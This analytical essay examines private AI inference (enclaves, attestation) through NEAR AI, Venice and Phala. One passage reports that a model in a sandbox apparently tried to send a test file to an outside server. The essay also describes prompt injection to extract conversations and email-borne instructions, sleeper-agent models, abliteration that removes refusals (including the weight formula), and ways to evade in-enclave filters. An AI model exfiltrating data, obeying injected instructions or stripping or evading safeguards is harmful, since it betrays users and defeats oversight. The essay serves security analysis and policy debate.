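The month's other failures came from systems around the enclave. Researchers at the security company Dragos exposed the first by putting traps in two million prompts. Moore (2026), in *Three breaches, endless leaks*, reports that they found three breached providers, as well as services that ignored customers' instructions not to retain data. Each prompt contained a unique web address and fake login keys for Amazon's cloud, according to *Data processing incidents at the inference providers behind OpenRouter* (2026). The keys led to an empty account. Only someone reading other people's prompts had reason to try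 one, and the researchers could trace each key to the prompt it came from. The thefts went on for months, according to Constantin (2026), in *Dragos planted 2m secrets in AI prompts and caught 3 hacked providers*.

OpenRouter's *Data Processing Incidents on Inference Providers* (2026) reports that the marketplace removed three providers and took 125 endpoints (each one provider's offering of a particular model) off its list of those that qualify as retaining no data. It withdrew some of these endpoints as a precaution. OpenRouter had not named the three providers by 1 December, but Miller says they were apparently AtlasCloud, GMICloud and Phala.

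Miller reports that Phala's breached server was running in a developer's bypass mode, and that the intruder also got in through a monitoring dashboard outside the enclave. He thinks the enclave would have stopped the theft if Phala had used it properly. An open-source developer, Steve Phillips, had already reported that Phala's production traffic was passing through software left in such a mode. Phala lost its main source of traffic because of the breach. OpenRouter had supplied most of that traffic, 40 to 75 billion tokens a day, and sent nothing after 11 November.

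It was also Phala's second break-in of the year. Phala's *Post-Mortem* (2026) describes how, on 1 June, an attacker used a bug in the company's management system to alter other customers' protected virtual machines. Phala reversed the changes and banned the accounts involved.

Ordinary providers leaked prompts too. OpenRouter links to notices from Novita and Together, which reported leaks affecting requests made in June and July. A customer who avoided enclaves in November would still have been exposed to leaks. Miller notes, however, that enclave services are overrepresented among the three removed providers, since they carry at most 0.5 per cent of OpenRouter's traffic. One case out of three is too few to establish a rate, and Phala's server had its protection bypassed, so the comparison is better evidence of how companies run enclaves than of whether enclaves work. Moore's method also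 detects only thieves who try the keys, so it would have missed someone who read the same prompts for trade secrets.

### The flaw in Venice's encryption

Venice resells models that run in other companies' enclaves, and its app encrypts each prompt so that only the enclave can read it. The enclave then encrypts its answer with a key that arrives with the request. Miller explains that in the format Venice uses, which NEAR AI designed, this key is in an unencrypted part of the request that Venice's own server rewrites every time. A dishonest employee or an intruder on that server could substitute another key and read the answer, though nobody has reported such a theft.

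A researcher who writes as KTibow reported the flaw in November and pointed out that Venice or Phala could steal the whole conversation, rather than one answer, by adding an instruction for the model to repeat everything said so far. Polosukhin had assured Labenz that nobody could inject extra prompts in an attested service. That assurance depends on the enclave being able to distinguish the user's words from words added in transit, and in this format it evidently could not.

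This would work even if the chip and the model were both as advertised. The encryption protected an answer only for whoever supplied the key, though Voorhees had told Venice's users in March that they could trust mathematics.

### Who was checking

Volunteers had come close to preventing NEAR AI's breach. Teemoon, a small company that makes an Android app for NEAR AI's service, has published a review of every software package that NEAR AI has released since July 2026, dozens in all. In August teemoon noted that SGLang's administrative functions had no password, and in September that only the proxy protected them from outside requests. By teemoon's own account, its audits "recorded the open door" but missed both steps that the intruder took, which were to get through a hole in the proxy and to run code using one of those functions.

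Four volunteer reviews had also examined Venice's encryption since March without finding KTibow's flaw. Miller admits that one was his own, and two were by Juraj Bednar, who had built his own program for encrypting Venice's traffic. The reviewers were capable, knew the subject well and were looking at the right code, so a customer who opens the public log and skims the source is unlikely to do better.

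Miller knows of only one professional audit of the software that these services share, zkSecurity's 2025 examination of dstack. He also found no private inference provider with a bug bounty (a standing offer to pay for reported flaws) that covers this software. The services therefore ask customers to rely on outside inspection that is mostly left to unpaid people.

Teemoon could find the missing password only because NEAR AI publishes its configuration, and Miller could use public code to trace the cause of the breach without waiting for the company to explain it. If a provider keeps its code and configuration secret, customers must wait for it to admit a failure, or for someone like Moore to set a trap. Attackers can also read public files, so openness helps defenders only if someone acts on what they find. Teemoon published its warning about the password in August, but NEAR AI still had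 not set one in November.

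## Would a working guarantee make an AI trustworthy?

If the chips are sound, the code in the enclave has no serious flaws and every check succeeds, a customer knows which model answered her and that the operator could not read her question. She still doesn't know whether the answer was honest. If a developer had trained the model to favour certain products or politicians, the enclave would run it the same way.

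IBTimes UK's *Alibaba AI Model Secretly Tried To Send Data To Beijing Server* (2026) describes a possible case. The AI company Cohere said that Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, an open-weight model from Alibaba, had tried to send a test file to a server in Beijing while running in a sandbox, a sealed-off test environment. Cohere competes with Alibaba, so someone else should repeat the test. If the claim is right, attestation would have correctly identified the model but not stopped it from sending the file. Only a rule against unapproved connections would have done that.

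### Polosukhin's reply

Polosukhin does not think verified inference is enough by itself. The approach he described to TWIML AI in 2025 adds open training, to eliminate hidden biases and "sleeper agents", and formal verification of what agents do.

A sleeper agent is a model that behaves well until it meets a trigger, such as a particular phrase or date. Testers who don't know the trigger will probably miss it. If the developer published the training data and code, outsiders could search them for examples that would train a model to behave this way. They could also repeat the training to see whether the developer had left anything out, though this would cost about as much as the original run. Even then, "eliminate" is too strong a word for what these checks could do, because the data for a large model can run to trillions of words, and a bias may come from the balance of the whole collection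 rather than from any single document.

NEAR AI has made the least progress on this part. Its private service runs other developers' open-weight models, and those developers rarely publish how they made them. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examines sixteen notable open releases and finds that none includes the data recipe that the standard definition of open-source AI requires. A Swiss public consortium has shown that fuller disclosure is possible by releasing a model's weights, data and training code. NEAR AI's planned decentralised network, by contrast, would let developers keep their weights secret. Enclaves could help a little. A machine that trained a model inside one could sign fingerprints of the data and code it used. The fingerprints wouldn't reveal what was in a secret dataset, but an investigator who later obtained the data could use them to confirm that it was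 the real set.

Verified inference, the part that NEAR AI sells, would show whether people are using the model examined in such an investigation. Without it, investigators could clear one model while customers received another.

Formal verification would cover an agent's actions regardless of the model's internal reasoning. According to TWIML AI, Polosukhin wants "composable guarantees", meaning guarantees about separate parts that combine into a guarantee about the whole. Suppose one proof shows that a payment tool rejects any payment above £100, and another shows that the agent can use the tool only five times a month. Together they show that the agent can't spend more than £500 a month, even if its model is a sleeper agent.

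NEAR AI's closest product is IronClaw, an open-source harness, the program that connects a model to its tools. It keeps passwords and access keys out of the text given to the model, isolates the tools, limits what each may do and records the agent's activity. If a malicious email instructs the agent to send its owner's bank password to a stranger, the model can't send it because it never received the password. Unless it has a bug, ordinary code can enforce this protection every time, and it can do the same for a rule that the agent may pay only certain suppliers.

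Such rules can't ensure that a permitted action is the right one. A forged invoice in the name of an approved supplier would satisfy them. The model or a separate filter would have to classify the message as genuine or forged, and any such check is only probabilistic. If a filter stops 99 per cent of attempts, an attacker who sends a hundred independent ones has a 63 per cent chance of getting at least one through. The activity record would help the owner discover a successful attempt afterwards.

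NEAR AI presents IronClaw as a set of enforced limits. Such limits are sensible engineering, but they fall short of the mathematical proofs Polosukhin has in mind.

### Misuse that nobody can see

AI companies usually train their models to refuse to help with crimes, and watch for requests that get past the refusals. Private inference rules out this monitoring, at least in its usual form. On 29 October 2026 NEAR AI also gave up the refusals for one group of models, when it launched "abliterated" models for cybersecurity.

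Abliteration removes a model's tendency to refuse. Engineers typically compare the model's internal activity on requests it refuses with its activity on requests it answers. The difference gives them a direction, written as a vector r of length one, that largely accounts for the refusals. They then replace each weight matrix W that writes to this activity with W − rrᵀW, so that it no longer contributes along r. The model keeps most of its other abilities. A start-up also called Abliteration did this to GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese laboratory Z.ai, the month after its release, according to 商傳媒's *AI安全擔憂之際 Abliteration反其道推「不說不」模型* (2026), a Taiwanese news report.

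In *The Right to Run*, published on 4 November, Abhishek Vaidyanathan of NEAR AI defends opening the company's uncensored models to every account. The company says it enforces limits elsewhere, but it has few options for doing so. A provider that can't read prompts can still suspend an account after a complaint, cap how much one customer uses, or restrict the tools a model can reach. NEAR AI also has an acceptable use policy, but its staff can't find violations by reading conversations.

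The company advertises the models as a way to find vulnerabilities before attackers do. Bianco (2026), writing for Cisco's security research group in *The safety penalty*, gives this some outside support, arguing that increasingly restrictive models hamper teams responding to an attack while their adversaries work without such constraints. Security teams also have good reason to want privacy, because a list of a company's unfixed security flaws would be valuable to a thief.

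The worry is that the same models are good at attacking. *Open weights, no brakes* (Vonk, 2026) summarises tests that Anthropic ran on GLM-5.3. In 50 of 410 attempts, the model built a complete exploit for a known bug in the part of Chrome that runs JavaScript. Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had judged too dangerous to release publicly, managed 56. A researcher also had GLM-5.3 search a popular browser for bugs for a day, spending less than an hour of their own time on it. The model found several unknown bugs and combined them into a web page that could read files on a visitor's computer. Removing the model's safeguards cost about $1,200. Anthropic sells closed models, so it benefits if people fear open ones, but its results are specific enough for others to check.

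Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, objected to Abliteration's product, saying that American companies were selling dangerous capabilities without any oversight. The objection applies to NEAR AI too. 商傳媒 notes that the US government's voluntary scheme for testing models before release does not cover open models.

NEAR AI could answer that anybody can download the weights. Michigan Public's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (2026) points out that developers can't monitor what people ask of models on their own computers, so the problem exists without private inference. That is a fair answer for attackers who have the hardware and skill to run a model themselves. But a hosted service gives the same ability to people who have neither, and private inference hides what they do with it.

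A possible compromise is to put the safety check inside the enclave. A small second model could screen each prompt there, block dangerous requests and report nothing to the operator, or only that a certain account had broken a rule. If the measurement covered this filter, customers could verify what it reported. They could also see if somebody added to the list of forbidden topics, which would matter to anyone worried about governments.

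Nobody at a private service could review the filter's mistakes. Suppose one prompt in 100,000 belongs to a real attack, and the filter wrongly flags one harmless prompt in 1,000. Out of a million prompts, it would flag about a thousand harmless ones and at most ten real attacks. An ordinary company's staff could read the flagged prompts and sort them, but a private service would have to block them all or accept that some attacks would succeed. Attackers could also practise against a public filter, or split an attack into innocent-looking pieces sent from several accounts. In-enclave checks therefore seem better suited to plainly forbidden requests than to cybersecurity, where a defender and an attacker may type the same words.

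### Doing without the enclave

People who run a model on their own computer get most of what Polosukhin promises without any attestation. They choose the file, can compare its fingerprint with the developer's, and don't send their questions to anyone. Vonk adds that nobody can take such a model away, raise its price or quietly change it. The Human Rights Foundation (HRF) welcomes Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 27B as an open-weight model small enough for high-end personal computers. Its 27 billion weights take up about 13.5 gigabytes at four bits each, a common level of compression.

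The main drawback of running a model on one's own device is that it is less capable. Mozilla puts the best open models about four months behind the best closed ones, but the strongest open models are generally too large for a laptop. *Sam Altman Absolutely Hates the Idea of People Running Their Own AI* (Tangermann, 2026) reports that Altman, whose company rents out models, thinks running them at home makes no sense at all. A model on the device may well be enough for summarising letters or answering routine questions, and its owner then doesn't need an enclave. An agent that works for hours on a difficult task is more likely to need a rented machine.

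Law and contracts can punish a careless company and compensate its customers after a leak, which hardware can't do, but they can't prevent the leak. They also offer little protection when the law itself demands the data. Barczentewicz, in *Meta AI's Incognito Chat*, warns that litigation such as the New York Times case against OpenAI could expose intimate fragments of millions of people's conversations with an AI system. A provider can't hand over readable text it never had. Altman has proposed giving conversations with AI a legal protection like professional secrecy. Barczentewicz is sympathetic, but thinks the strongest version of that argument needs a "credible technical floor". On this view, private inference and legal protection support each other.

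An outside auditor studies a system for a few weeks, whereas attestation can cover every request. But an auditor can find flaws that attestation misses, as Trail of Bits did in WhatsApp's private AI feature before its launch.

### The EFF's stricter standard

The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, considers enclaves in the context of secure messaging. Portnoy and Klosowski (2026), in *Secure Messaging and AI Remain In Conflict Despite the Promise of TEEs*, begin with the assumption behind apps such as Signal and WhatsApp that a conversation is private to the people in it. End-to-end encryption helps provide a mathematical guarantee that the company carrying the messages can't read them. Nobody can guarantee what happens once a message reaches the other person's phone, and AI features in messaging apps make it even less clear where the privacy ends. Portnoy and Klosowski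 are less concerned when the phone does all the computing, but they do not accept that an enclave on a company's server removes the conflict between AI and secure messaging.

In slides from 2026, Knodel explains that end-to-end encryption relies on mathematical problems being hard to solve, while an enclave, or trusted execution environment, relies on hardware. Knodel recommends processing messages on the user's device whenever possible. The technologist dkg goes further in *AI and Secure Messaging Don't Mix*, calling the foundations of confidential cloud computing shaky, especially against an adversary as powerful as Meta.

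Polosukhin and the EFF disagree less than they seem to, because they compare enclaves with different things. Polosukhin compares them with ordinary AI services, whose operators can read everything, while the EFF compares them with encrypted messaging, whose operators can't read anything. An enclave can be better than the first and worse than the second. A lawyer who already pastes contracts into a commercial chatbot gains privacy by moving to an attested service. Two friends on Signal would lose some privacy if one of them turned on a server-based assistant, which the other might never know about.

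For that reason, the EFF also makes demands about consent. It wants messaging companies to stop AI features from automatically leaking encrypted conversations and to give users an accessible way to turn off AI access. It also wants AI built into a phone's operating system to be kept out of encrypted conversations unless the user has opted in. An enclave alone meets none of these demands, because they concern whether the AI should receive the data at all.

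### Green's objection about agents

The cryptographer Matthew Green is more willing to believe that the hardware works. In June 2026 he discussed Apple's plans for Siri on his blog, Cryptography Engineering. Apple intends to combine Google's Gemini models and confidential computing with its own Private Cloud Compute, a private inference system it introduced in 2024. Green thinks this is probably good enough to stop Apple and Google from looking at people's data during inference, but he is nervous about what the assistant does next.

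His example is a business dinner for six. The agent reads the host's messages to find out who is free and what the guests can't eat. It learns that a guest called Mike is allergic to Szechuan pepper, and also that he is having an affair. To find a restaurant, the agent has to consult a search engine or a more powerful public model, and the efficient way is to upload everything it knows about the guests. The enclave has worked as promised, but the search company has learned a great deal. If that company also designed the agent, it has an obvious motive to make the queries revealing.

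Strangers are another danger. Green uses the programmer Simon Willison's term "lethal trifecta" for an agent that has private data, reads untrusted text and can send messages out. Someone can trick such an agent into forwarding its owner's secrets by hiding an instruction in an email. Green also fears governments. An agent that sees everything could report crimes, and the UK already has the power to demand that companies change their systems. He concludes that protection from these dangers lies, if anywhere, in "law and politics and corporate incentives".

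One reader replied that Green had misunderstood Siri. Citing press briefings, the reader said Apple's agents have no access to the public internet and rely on an index that Apple compiles separately. That would stop the leak to search engines, but the reader admitted that it is then unclear how Siri could book a table.

Green's objection applies directly to Polosukhin's argument, because Polosukhin wants private inference so that people can give agents nearly all their data. NEAR AI's web search already sends text out of the enclave in queries to Brave. IronClaw's limits could stop an agent from contacting unapproved services, but an approved search engine would still receive whatever text the agent sent it.

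Polosukhin has a better answer to Green's point about who controls the agent. Green says the difference between a helpful agent, an advertising bot and a government spy is mainly prompting, perhaps with some further training. If the published and measured code includes the system prompt, a customer can check it for an instruction to report suspicious behaviour. That check fails if the developer has instead trained the model to report such behaviour, because nobody can simply read this from the weights.

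### Does private inference need decentralisation?

Apple's system is one of several at large companies. *The Day the Provider Stopped Reading Your Chats* (2026) describes Meta's Incognito Chat, which uses AMD's enclaves and NVIDIA's confidential processors to hide conversations from Meta's own administrators. Meta has also announced Side Chat, which would give private help inside an existing WhatsApp conversation. Miller notes that OpenAI and Anthropic are also exploring private inference.

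These projects support what Polosukhin says about privacy, since companies with far more customers than NEAR AI have decided that a promise not to look at users' data is worth backing with hardware. A NEAR AI post that Raptor Group republished calls verifiable privacy "a prerequisite for user-owned AI". That may be true, but the projects also show that private inference does not depend on user ownership.

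Polosukhin could reply that a customer of a closed model still depends on its owner. She can't study the weights, and she can't take them elsewhere if the company changes the model or a government orders it off the market, as happened to Anthropic's Fable 5. *Why Open-Weight AI Models Are Critical for Freedom*, a December 2026 article in the Journal of Democracy, makes a similar political case, describing open-weight models as the one thing that allows activists to fight authoritarianism. This is a strong reply, but the benefit comes from open weights, which any company can offer on enclaves without a blockchain. NEAR AI's plan to host encrypted weights would remove that benefit.

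He could also argue that a blockchain would help outsiders monitor upgrades. If it recorded every approval, they would be more likely to notice a company approving a version that keeps copies of prompts, for example under a court order. But an ordinary public log that several independent organisations copy and watch could do the same. A blockchain would add more if many parties had to agree before an upgrade took effect, though they would still need to understand the code they were approving.

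Green's conclusion suggests a different argument for user ownership. If the remaining protection depends partly on corporate incentives, it matters who owns the company. A company owned by its users has less reason to use their dinner plans for advertising. But people can hold a token without using the service, and these holders may want the advertising revenue. NEAR AI itself still seeks data from its users, and in November 2026 it introduced a Mac app that gives people credits for the data they choose to share.
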